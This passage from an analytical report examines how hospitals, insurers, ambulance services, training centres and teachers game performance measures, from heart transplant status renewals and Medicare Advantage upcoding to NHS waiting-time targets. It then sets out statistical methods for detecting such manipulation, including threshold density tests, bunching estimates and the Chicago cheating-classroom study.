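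| Reason for status 3 | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pump clot: renewal forms | 699 | 3 |
| Pump clot: patients | 75 | 13 |
| Pump clot: average days at this status | 152 | 24 |
| Erythema: renewal forms | 339 | 514 |
| Erythema: patients | 68 | 135 |
| Erythema: average days at this status | 86 | 71 |

Part of the fall in clot forms is due to less frequent renewals. Each renewal used to last 14 days and now lasts 90, so the same patients waiting for the same time would have needed roughly 110 forms instead of 699. The time patients spent at this status is a better measure because it does not depend on how often hospitals fill in a form. Multiplying the number of patients by their average days at this status gives about 11,400 patient-days before the change and 300 after it, a fall of 97%.

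The new rule probably caused much of this fall, but it may have excluded urgent patients as well as doubtful ones. A stroke had been one way to show that a pump had a clot, and the old rule let a hospital renew the status every two weeks by submitting another form. One patient had 36 renewals. Doctors who renewed because of an old stroke may have believed that the danger remained, and may not have broken any rule. OPTN also tightened the conditions for first qualifying, so the figures don't show how much of the fall came from stricter renewals and how much from stricter entry.

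Clots may also have become less common. *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy* (Ahn, Attia and colleagues, 2026) reports pump thrombosis rates of 12.4% for the HeartWare pump and 3.2% for the newer HeartMate 3. A shift to the newer pump would reduce renewals even if every hospital had always been honest. But it probably would not eliminate nearly all of them within two years, since the newer pump still causes some clots.

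Some hospitals may have switched to another justification. Time at status 3 for erythema rose by about 3,700 patient-days, but even if the whole increase came from patients whose hospitals would previously have reported a clot, it would account for only a third of the fall in status 3 time for clots. The other patients may have moved to a lower tier, obtained an exception or received a transplant. Investigators would have to compare the 699 forms with the patients' medical records to find out how many were unjustified.

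### Fewer deaths and better reasons for using pumps

The new tiers seem to have helped some of the sickest patients. Quader and colleagues report that waiting-list deaths in the most urgent group fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. Among patients on ECMO, deaths on the waiting list fell from 19.3% to 6.3%, and the typical wait fell from seven days to four. Bradbrook and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients alive six months after a transplant, which was 93.6% before the policy and 92.7% after it.

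Gaming can lower the death rate in a tier without making anyone safer. If 100 patients with a 20% risk of death are joined by 100 with a 4% risk, the average risk falls to 12%. The improvement among patients on ECMO is more convincing because it compares people on the same treatment and their wait became shorter. But doctors may have started using ECMO on patients who were somewhat less ill.

Shorter waits also gave doctors a medical reason to use temporary pumps. One study cited by Carmack found that patients at status 2 typically received a heart within six days. A balloon pump makes sense for a patient who needs support for a week, but one who must wait many months may be better off with an implanted pump, which offers a chance to go home. A doctor who chose the balloon pump for this reason would be responding to the policy, but might well be choosing the better treatment.

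The policy also lowered the priority of stable patients with an implanted pump, who used to be in the second-highest tier but now start at status 4. The number of candidates with implanted pumps fell from 1,644 in October 2018 to 1,335 in June 2025, according to Ahn, Attia and colleagues. To restore some priority, OPTN approved a rule, due to start in September 2026, that moves these patients to status 3 after six years on the pump and to status 2 after eight. Doctors can't shorten the required time, so this proxy is hard to game. But few patients are likely to benefit, since only 47 of the 3,779 candidates whose outcome was known were still waiting after six years.

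The low death rate among patients with balloon pumps is similarly ambiguous. OPTN's committee took it to mean that many of them were not urgent enough for status 2. Some clinicians replied that it showed how well the pumps worked. Both could be true, and comparing death rates cannot settle the question, because a pump raises a patient's priority while lowering the risk of death that priority is supposed to reflect.

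Exceptions also serve some patients whom the tiers rank too low. Some candidates have antibodies that would attack most donor hearts, so they may need higher priority to have a fair chance of a match. Others have stiff or malformed hearts that pumps cannot easily support, so they cannot qualify through the treatments that the tiers reward. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues say that their results are not an argument for abolishing exceptions. Two hospitals with the same number of exceptions may have different reasons for them, and counting the forms does not show what the doctors believed or what they would have done without the reward.

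### From intensive care beds to false records

American liver allocation used to have a similar weakness, because patients in intensive care got higher priority. According to OPTN's ethics paper, hospitals used intensive care more in areas with more competing transplant centres, although their patients were not correspondingly sicker. The authorities also alleged that in the 1990s three Chicago hospitals falsely reported patients as critically ill to justify keeping them in intensive care. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties.

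OPTN then stopped using intensive care stays to set priority and adopted the MELD score, which estimates the severity of liver disease mainly from blood tests. Doctors could no longer raise a patient's priority by admitting the patient to intensive care, but they could still report false information.

Doctors in Germany made liver patients appear much sicker than they were. At the university hospital in Göttingen, they falsely reported that patients had received dialysis, which raises the MELD score because it indicates kidney failure. The patients avoided an unnecessary treatment but still moved ahead of others who needed a liver more urgently.

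According to OPTN's paper, the scandal led to multiple convictions. In the best-known prosecution, however, a court in Göttingen acquitted the surgeon in 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017.

Organ donation in Germany fell by 20% to 40% after the scandal, according to the same paper, and transplants also fell significantly. The paper attributes this to a loss of public confidence, although comparing donations before and after the scandal cannot rule out other causes. If that is right, the false liver records also harmed patients waiting for other organs. One donor can provide a heart and two kidneys as well as a liver, and a family that no longer trusts the system may refuse to donate any of them.

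## Hospitals, insurers and contractors paid or judged by a number

Transplant hospitals game the waiting list one patient at a time, but governments pay or judge many other providers on their combined results for all their patients or clients. Suppose a health service pays a physiotherapy clinic more for serious injuries and judges it by the share of patients who recover within six weeks. The clinic could recode its cases, by recording a sprain as a torn ligament. It could choose easier cases, by finding reasons to turn away patients over 80. Or it could shift its effort or timing towards what the health service counts, by giving extra sessions to patients in their fifth week and neglecting those who have already missed the deadline.

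Entering a false code is misreporting, but a clinic can also choose its patients or shift its effort while keeping every record accurate. The harm then falls on people who don't appear in the figures. Blocking one of these tactics can make another more attractive, a recurring problem in American health insurance for the elderly, the largest and best-studied case.

### How a diagnosis becomes money

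Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Members can instead join a private plan through Medicare Advantage. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in its yearly review, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), that 55% of those eligible had done so in 2025. It expects the government to pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

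The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, pays a plan a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much treatment the member needs. If the amount were the same for everyone, a plan could profit by attracting healthy people and putting off sick ones. CMS therefore pays more for members whom it expects to cost more:

payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score adds a weight for the member's age and sex to a weight for each serious condition on record. The recorded diagnoses are the proxy, and the plan and its doctors supply them.

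In an invented example, a plan covers a 76-year-old woman with diabetes, and the base rate is $12,000 a year. Her age and sex add 0.50 to her score and diabetes without complications adds 0.10, so the plan receives $12,000 × 0.60 = $7,200. Then a nurse working for the plan notices some numbness in her feet, and a doctor changes the code to diabetes with complications, which adds 0.30 instead of 0.10. The score rises to 0.80 and the payment to $9,600. If she needs no additional treatment, the plan keeps the extra $2,400.

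The new code may well be correct. Doctors in traditional Medicare, who mostly earn the same whatever diagnosis they write down, might never have bothered to record the numbness. But even a correct code can lead to an overpayment, because CMS bases the weights on the costs of patients in traditional Medicare. For example, doctors there might record a circulatory disease only in patients with symptoms, who cost an extra $3,000 a year. A plan that screens all its members would also find people with a mild form, who cost an extra $200, and would receive $3,000 for each of them without recording anything false.

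### How much higher the scores are

Comparing plan members' scores with other patients' scores doesn't show how much of the difference is due to coding, since one group may be sicker. Geruso and Layton (2020) avoided this problem in *Upcoding* by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, whether in traditional Medicare or a private plan. People do not become sicker by changing insurer, so the county's average should stay the same when some of them switch. If 10% of patients switch and the average rises by 1%, the switchers' scores must have risen by about 10%.

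Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in traditional Medicare. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), a university summary of the working paper, reports that the increase was largest where insurers and doctors were most closely integrated, as in plans that doctors own. This makes sense because an insurer that shares its income with doctors can more easily persuade them to look for codes. The method assumes that people in the counties where private plans were growing fastest were not becoming sicker for other reasons.

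MedPAC projected that higher coding would cost $40 billion in 2025. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure to show why the design of such formulas matters. For 2026, MedPAC projects a cost of $22 billion. It expects plan members' scores to be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and about 4% higher after a 5.9% cut that CMS applies to every plan.

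Most of the drop seems to come from V28, a new version of the formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the difference in coding by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. MedPAC also had newer data, which showed plans' scores growing more slowly. The two projections are not strictly comparable, because the latest one includes patients with kidney failure for the first time. Plans may also still have been adding codes. The difference was about 14% in 2024, so two more reductions of 2.9 points should have brought it to about 8%, but MedPAC expects 10%.

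The insurance industry disputes these estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. If that is the difference before the 5.9% cut, the cut already takes more from plans than they gain by coding, but if it is the difference after the cut, plans still gain about half as much as MedPAC estimates.

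Neither estimate shows how much of the difference is due to fraud. MedPAC lists both fraud and more thorough record-keeping among the causes, and considers it often impossible to separate them with the available data. Members have little reason to complain in either case, because plans use some of the money to offer extra benefits such as eye care and lower charges. Taxpayers and everyone who pays Medicare premiums, including people in traditional Medicare, bear the cost.

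### Codes added after the visit

Investigators have more direct evidence of how some providers obtained their codes. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which both insures and treats patients, agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations covering 2009 to 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, Kaiser searched patients' medical histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then urged doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Kaiser also allegedly set targets for doctors and clinics and linked bonuses to meeting them.

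Medicare accepts a diagnosis only if the record of a face-to-face visit supports it. For outpatients, the condition must also have required or affected care at that visit, so a code can be invalid even if the patient has the disease. The government alleged that many of the added diagnoses had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the dispute. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports Kaiser's position that the lawsuits concerned how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements.

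The government alleged that Kaiser added roughly 500,000 diagnoses and received about $1 billion for them, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Kaiser's $556M Medicare Advantage whistleblower lawsuit*. That is about $2,000 per diagnosis, each of which may have taken a doctor a few minutes. If the allegation was correct, Kaiser paid a little over half of what it had gained, 8 to 17 years later. An insurer that expected this outcome would have had a financial reason to add the diagnoses even if it was certain to be caught.

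The Villages Health, a group of clinics in Florida, reported itself over changes to patients' files. Central Florida Public Media's *The Villages Health's $541 million settlement highlights the cost of 'upcoding'* (2026) describes how staff went back into the files months later to add diagnoses, and sometimes treatments or monitoring to go with them. The clinics then sent the changes to three insurers. Federal authorities allege that the group itself gained an extra $361 million between 2020 and 2024. It later filed for bankruptcy, and the insurer Humana bought it.

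Auditors have also found many unsupported codes in ordinary plans. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the US health department's inspector general audited one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan. The auditors concluded that both had often exaggerated how ill their members were, and that this led to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

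Critics had accused UnitedHealth's HouseCalls programme, which sends clinicians to members' homes, of generating diagnoses to raise payments. According to the company, an external review found support in patients' medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses from these visits (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). If so, few of the diagnoses were invented. But a review of medical records cannot show whether the payments were right, because a home visit can find mild, real conditions that a traditional Medicare doctor would not have recorded, and these can raise the payment by more than the patient's care costs.

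### Three corrections and their side effects

CMS's simplest countermeasure is to cut all plans' scores by the same percentage. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9%, and CMS has never used its power to cut more. For the invented patient, this reduces the payment for an upcoded score of 0.80 from $9,600 to about $9,034. But it also reduces the payment to a plan that left her score at 0.60, from $7,200 to about $6,775.

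Coding varies too much between plans for a single cut to suit them all. MedPAC found that 16% of members in 2024 were in plans where scores were inflated by less than the cut, while eight companies had scores more than 20% above the level in traditional Medicare. After the cut, a plan whose scores are 3% too high receives about 3% too little, and a plan whose scores are 20% too high receives about 13% too much. A plan has to inflate its scores by roughly 6% to break even, so the cut gives plans below that level a reason to code more aggressively. Plans that already do so can also afford better benefits and attract members from the others.

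CMS can instead remove diagnoses from the formula. In 2024 it dropped protein-calorie malnutrition and angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) to make payments less sensitive to aggressive coding. Plans now gain nothing from adding either code, but they also receive nothing extra for a member who really is malnourished and needs expensive care. Kaur and colleagues argue that a formula should sometimes keep an easily manipulated diagnosis, depending on how well it predicts costs and what else is in the formula.

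Another correction gives related diagnoses the same weight. CMS has done this for diabetes with and without complications. If both had a weight of 0.20 in the invented formula, the plan would receive $8,400 for the 76-year-old woman under either code, and nobody would have a financial reason to switch from one to the other. The plan would still receive more money if diabetes were recorded for someone who doesn't have it.

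The equal weights make some patients more profitable than others. Suppose that diabetics without complications cost $7,200 and those with complications cost $9,600. If the plan is paid $8,400 for each, it gains $1,200 on every member without complications and loses $1,200 on every member with them. It might respond by leaving the best foot clinic out of its network to discourage sicker diabetics from enrolling. Michael Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, but he also stressed that without risk adjustment, insurers would design plans only for low-cost members.

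Researchers have made other proposals to avoid this trade-off. Kaur and colleagues mention ignoring diagnoses found only in a later review of the patient's chart, and adding information from surveys of patients, who have no stake in the plan's payment. On 16 November 2026, CMS proposed stricter audits that could recover an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Audits do not change the weights, so they do not make sick members less attractive to insurers. They also let the plan keep whatever it earns from codes that are accurate but overpriced.

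### Choosing patients and trainees

Plans already gain more from the mix of people who join them than from coding. MedPAC attributes $57 billion of the extra cost of Medicare Advantage in 2026 to favourable selection, meaning that people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join a private plan. Coding adds $22 billion. The total extra cost is $76 billion, after subtracting the $3 billion that plans would save compared with traditional Medicare if neither effect existed.

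This selection happens among people with the same score. Two members may both score 0.80 and bring in $9,600, but one avoids doctors and costs $7,000 while the other sees several specialists and costs $12,200. A plan with few specialists and a lot of paperwork will appeal more to the first. MedPAC doesn't claim that insurers cause all of this selection. People who rarely use care may mind a restricted choice of doctors less, and would join such a plan even if its designers had never thought about selection.

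For an insurer, even a very sick patient can be an easy case if the payment exceeds the cost of care. In 2018, plans roughly broke even on the medical costs of patients with kidney failure, before overheads. By 2023, these patients were no healthier, but Medicare was paying plans 12% more than their medical care cost.

Publishing the death rates of surgeons' patients may give surgeons a reason to avoid difficult cases. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. Death rates are about 2%, so a surgeon who does 100 operations a year expects two deaths, and one more raises the rate by half. Bevan and Hood point out that adjusting for how ill patients were can't remove the effect of one unlucky case.

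Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, job-training centres in the United States could earn extra money by meeting standards for how many of their trainees found work and how much they earned. But the trainees most likely to find work are not necessarily those who benefit most from training. Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of getting a job without training and 85% with it, while another has a 20% chance without training and 45% with it. Training raises the second applicant's chance by five times as much, but a centre that wants to meet its standard will choose the first, a practice economists call cream-skimming.

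In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002), James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith estimated what training achieved by using an experiment at 16 centres that had randomly assigned applicants to training or to a control group. They found that the short-term results the government rewarded were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to the long-term effects of training, but that cream-skimming caused only small gains or losses in efficiency.

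If trainees with good short-term results benefit about as much from training as the others do, a centre that favours them does not change the total benefit by much. But it does change who gets help, which matters in a programme meant for disadvantaged people. The weak relationship is also a serious problem because the government was paying bonuses for results that were a poor measure of whether the training worked.

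Training centres could also improve their figures after they had chosen the trainees. A trainee counted as employed or unemployed on the day the centre closed the case, and staff had some freedom to choose that day. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that centres timed these closures to increase their awards. A centre could immediately close the case of a trainee who had a job, and keep an unemployed trainee's case open in the hope that they would find one. It could also close a batch of unemployed trainees' cases in a year when it had already missed its standard. Courty and Marschke concluded that the practice made the training itself less effective.

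### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English hospitals and ambulance services came under unusually strong pressure to meet targets in the early 2000s. From 2001 the government published a star rating for each local organisation in the National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers with poor results risked public embarrassment or dismissal. Bevan and Hood call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

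The ambulance target required crews to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but some services still managed only about 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became central to their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

Part of this improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them below eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls gradually, if unevenly, with each extra minute, but records from such services showed a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it, much like the surplus of passing scores on New York's regraded exams.

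Services could also change which calls counted. The share of emergencies they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, which is hard to explain by differences in local health. Crews sometimes gave priority to a less serious case because it was in the top category, while a patient in more urgent need waited.

There were also strong allegations that some services moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns. If an ambulance can reach 10 town calls within eight minutes for every 6 in the country, moving it to a town will raise the percentage of calls the service reaches on time and probably help more people overall. But rural patients will wait longer, and the percentage will be the same whether a rural call takes 12 minutes or 25.

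### Did the four-hour target help patients?

Another target required emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours. The share of patients who spent longer than that in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals improved the figure by bringing in extra staff or cancelling planned operations during the period when officials measured performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances, which could delay help for the next emergency. To meet a related target, that patients should get a bed within 12 hours of admission, staff put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

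In a survey for 2004–05, 77% of patients said they had spent less than four hours in the department, compared with an official figure of 96%. Patients may misremember, or start counting from when they arrived in the ambulance. But the share reporting less than four hours had risen from 69% two years earlier. Hospitals could not alter patients' answers, so this rise suggests that waits had really become shorter, even if the official figures overstated how short they were.

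The evidence on planned operations is similarly mixed. In March 2003, hospitals in England reported that almost nobody on the waiting list had waited more than a year for admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English hospital organisations found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three. If those 41 were typical and the auditors did not miss much, false records can't explain most of the difference between England and its neighbours.

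A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018) by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, strengthened the case for the four-hour target. It used the pile-up of patients who left just before four hours to estimate how long patients would have stayed in emergency departments without the target, with much the same method as the study of New York's exam scores. The target shortened affected patients' visits by about 19 minutes on average and reduced their deaths by about 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to hospital, sometimes probably to end the recorded wait. The study attributed the lives saved more to the shorter waits than to the additional admissions.

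Deaths are much harder to misreport than waiting times, so this is strong evidence of a real benefit, although the estimate depends on correctly working out what would have happened without the target. It is consistent with Bevan and Hood, who accepted that performance might have improved but said that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. Suppose 100 patients would have stayed for five hours without the target. Under the target, a hospital treats 60 of them faster, keeps 30 in ambulances to delay the start of their recorded waits, and is late with 10. It reports 90 successes, a third of them false, but the 60 patients treated faster are still better off.

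A target's effect on patients also depends on the kind of effort it encourages. Extra staff in an emergency department help patients if they stay all year, but do much less good if they are there only for the week when officials measure waiting times. Even a cluster of patients leaving close to the four-hour limit is ambiguous, because it includes both patients whom staff rushed to treat in time and patients who could have left after two hours if staff had seen a reason to hurry.

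A study of emergency patients also cannot detect harm to people waiting for other care. At one major hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. The hospital's incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their vision as a result over two years, and the real number was probably higher.

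## Detecting gaming in records, and the errors of detection

Few services keep anything like that hospital's incident forms, so investigators usually have to look for gaming in records that people may have gamed. They compare the records with an estimate of what they would show without gaming. The estimate might come from cases on the other side of a threshold, or from a survey that carried no reward, and its source determines which kinds of gaming the comparison will miss.

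### Jumps at a threshold

If applicants can't control their scores exactly, roughly as many should end up just below a threshold as just above it. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, built a test on this idea. McCrary gives the example of a doctor who plans to give a heart drug to the patients in one waiting room and a placebo to those in another. If patients learn of the plan, the first room will become crowded.

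The test needs only the scores and the position of the threshold. The analyst counts the cases in narrow bins, none of which spans the threshold, and fits a line to the counts on each side, giving the nearest bins the most weight. The two lines give the density of cases just above the threshold (f₊) and just below it (f₋). McCrary's measure is the log difference between them:

θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If a poverty programme has 150 households per point just below its threshold and 100 per point just above it, θ is ln 100 − ln 150, or about −0.41. The analyst divides θ by its standard error and usually treats a result beyond ±1.96 as a real jump, since chance alone would produce such a result only 5% of the time. McCrary applied the test to the US House of Representatives. The Democrats' share of the vote in House elections showed no jump at 50%, as expected in contests that neither side can control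 precisely. The tallies of votes on bills did show a jump at the point where a bill passes. Members can see how their colleagues voted, so they can trade promises and check that others kept them.

*Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, 2018) introduced a newer version, which fits a curve to the share of cases at or below each score and uses the curve's slope as the density. The analyst still has to choose how far from the threshold to look, but not a bin width. McConnell and Millán-Quijano used this version in Georgia, where scores bunched only after families had asked for reassessments.

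A test may find no jump only because it has too few cases. Suppose θ is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.25. The analyst would report no significant jump, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.59 to 0.39, which includes a density 80% higher just below the threshold than just above it. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 such tests with data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of them could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. The usual tests can also perform poorly when scores take only certain values, according to *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016). Scores on New York's English exams are an example, because one essay point typically moved the final score by four.

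Even with plenty of data, McCrary's test can miss gaming in opposite directions because the effects cancel out. He imagines teachers marking an exam that decides which pupils attend summer school. They fail some pupils who would benefit from summer school and pass an equal number who would be harmed by it. There are false marks on both sides of the threshold, but the number of pupils on each side is unchanged. The test would also miss gaming in a programme where every applicant lowered their score by 10 points, because the whole distribution would shift without a break. Nor would it detect gaming far from the threshold, like that of the Uruguayan workers who left the payroll.

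### Estimating how many people moved

A density test shows whether there is a jump at the threshold, but not how many people moved across it. To estimate that number, economists can fit a smooth curve to the cases outside a window around the threshold and extend it through the window, as in the study of New York's exams. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!* is a guide to the method.

The table gives invented figures for a benefit that goes to people who earn less than 800 a month. The window runs from 750 to 899. Outside it, the number of people falls by 20 from each bin to the next, so a straight line fits well.

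| Monthly earnings | People in the records | People expected from the line | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600–649 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 650–699 | 380 | 380 | 0 |
| 700–749 | 360 | 360 | 0 |
| 750–799 | 460 | 340 | +120 |
| 800–849 | 230 | 320 | −90 |
| 850–899 | 270 | 300 | −30 |
| 900–949 | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 950–999 | 260 | 260 | 0 |

There are 120 more people than expected just below the limit and 120 fewer above it. About 19% of the 620 people who would have earned between 800 and 899 therefore seem to have moved below 800, whether they actually earned less or the records only show that they did.

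The calculation assumes that people move only a short distance and in one direction. If some leave the register, the missing cases will outnumber the excess ones. People who face the same limit every year may also hold back their earnings for so long that even the bins outside the window no longer show what they would have earned without the limit.

The choice of curve can greatly affect the estimate. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, re-examined American tax records to estimate how strongly reported income responds to tax rates. Raising the highest power in the standard method's equation from 7 to 10, which makes the curve more flexible, lowered the estimated response from 0.44 to 0.30. Song's method, which adjusts for how the tax shifts incomes above the threshold, gave about 0.41 and was much less sensitive to this choice.

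More data would not settle the matter. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang, 2026) proves, for a model of a tax threshold, that different responses can produce exactly the same records when combined with different distributions of what people would have earned without the threshold. In the invented example, the true numbers without the limit might have been 380, 300 and 280 instead of 340, 320 and 300. Only 80 people would then have moved, but the second column of the table would be identical. Huang shows that this uncertainty shrinks when the incentive is weaker, because people don't move as far, but there are then fewer movers to count.

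### Innocent pile-ups

Wages bunch at round numbers for reasons unrelated to benefits. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found this in administrative records, so the bunching isn't just due to people rounding their answers in surveys. If a benefit covers people who earn up to and including 800, workers whose employers like round figures will cluster at 800 and qualify. To distinguish this from gaming, an analyst can check for similar spikes at 700 and 900, where there is no benefit to gain.

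A spike that would mostly exist without the benefit is weak evidence of gaming, however precisely the analyst measures it. If 1,000 people earn exactly 800 and the analyst estimates that 900 would have done so anyway, the remaining 100 appear to be gamers. But if the estimate is off by 5% in either direction, the true number of gamers is 145 or 55.

Outreach can also create a jump. Suppose a charity helps poor families apply, and its volunteers first run each family's answers through the formula to avoid wasting anyone's time. They submit applications for families who score just below the threshold and tell those just above it not to apply. The records will then show a sharp break at the threshold even though every answer is true.

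### Comparing with records that carried no reward

Analysts can avoid guessing at a curve if they have similar data from people with nothing to gain. Camacho and Conover did this in Colombia with household surveys, which had no break at 47. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes a related approach that takes the comparison group from another population or period with a different threshold.

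Comparing the register with an honest survey of the same population can reveal gaming that leaves the distribution smooth. If every applicant lowers their score by 10 points, the register's average will be 10 points below the survey's. However, the averages could also differ because the surveyors defined a room differently or because poorer families were more likely to apply.

The comparison data may also contain misreporting. The Indonesian households that hid their televisions did so in a survey with no role in choosing beneficiaries, so an analyst who checked the census against that survey would have underestimated the misreporting in the census.

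### Finding cheating classrooms in Chicago

Some gaming leaves traces in the answers, as when the Colombian officials recorded the same answers for thousands of families. Jacob and Levitt developed the best-known method for finding such traces in *Rotten Apples* (2003). They had every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave in the city's yearly multiple-choice tests between 1993 and 2000. If a teacher changes the answer sheets, the class's scores should jump that year and fall back the next, because the jump did not come from learning. The altered answers may also form an unlikely pattern.

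To find the jumps, Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They combined two years of ranks as follows:

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. Pupils who had an excellent teacher keep more of what they learned, so their class might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, which gives a score of 1.15.

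To judge the answers, they estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer to each question, based on the pupil's background and scores in other years. They then ranked the classes on four measures:

- **The least likely block of identical answers to consecutive questions.** It is not surprising if ten bright pupils all get the first five questions right, because those are usually easy. It is suspicious if all fifteen pupils in a weak class get the last five right.
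- **How closely the pupils' answers matched across the whole test.** Changing wrong answers to right ones makes the sheets more alike.
- **How much the matching varied between questions.** A teacher who alters only some questions makes the answers to those unusually similar.
- **How often pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong,** compared with other pupils who had the same total.

The sum of the four squared ranks measures how suspicious a class's answers are. In most classes, this sum was weakly related to jumps in scores, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large jumps rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in the ordinary classes to estimate how many of the suspicious ones would have had large jumps anyway, and treated the excess as cheating.

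Suppose that, out of 10,000 classes, 500 are in the top 5% for suspicious answers. If the two indicators were unrelated, about 25 of those 500 would also be in the top 5% for jumps. If the records show 135 classes in both groups, the excess is 110, or 1.1% of all classes. Calculating this excess doesn't require deciding which 25 of the 135 are innocent.

Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, depending on the cutoffs, and in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one of the four tests in a year. These estimates depend on the assumption that the two indicators would have stayed weakly related among the most suspicious classes if nobody had cheated. As one check, they assigned pupils at random to imaginary classes, and the method found no cheating there.

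The apparent cheating was also more common where teachers had more reason or opportunity for it. It increased in low-achieving classes after the city began putting weak schools on probation and making pupils repeat a year. It was 65% less common in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests.

Jacob and Levitt's method missed a lot of moderate cheating. When they altered three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, it identified the class only 4% of the time. When they altered six answers for half the class, it identified the class less than 60% of the time. They also simulated a teacher who honestly raised half the class's scores by six questions, and the method wrongly flagged that teacher as a cheat 2% of the time.

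### Testing the suspects again

In 2002, Chicago's school authorities let Jacob and Levitt test their predictions, as the two economists describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Specially trained staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original. The economists had to choose most of the classes without knowing the next year's scores, so they relied on suspicious answers and that year's score gains.

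They chose 51 classes with both suspicious answers and unusually large gains. They also chose 21 with suspicious answers but no unusual gains, where poor teachers might have cheated to hide their poor teaching. Another 17 had large gains but ordinary answers, and so probably had good teachers. The table shows the average results in points. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year.

| Classes | Original gain in reading | Change on reading retest | Change on maths retest |
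|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Ordinary answers, large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |

The economists picked another 24 classes at random and retested them on only part of the exam. These classes lost an average of 2.3 points. Pupils may have tried less hard on a retest that did not count, but that can't explain why the suspected classes lost so much more than the others.

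The retests also showed that getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong was the best predictor of a fall in scores. Identical blocks of answers were a fairly weak predictor, even though they look incriminating.

Chicago officials investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls in scores, visiting the schools and examining the answer sheets for erasures. They needed this further evidence because they could not tell from a false score who had falsified it. Most cases looked like the work of individual teachers, but in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators.

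### Checking later outcomes

If some people with a high need score later do much better than others with the same score, the score probably overstated their need. For example, heart patients whom hospitals listed at status 1 by exception were less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant than others at that status.

Analysts can sometimes make this comparison without knowing which individuals gamed the rule. The World Bank's guide describes how to combine later outcomes with a bunching estimate. In the earlier table, 460 people reported earning 750–799, of whom 340 would have been there anyway. Suppose that the 460 earn an average of 950 a year later, and that people in neighbouring bins suggest an average of 900 for the 340. The other 120 must then average

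(460 × 950 − 340 × 900) / 120 ≈ 1,092

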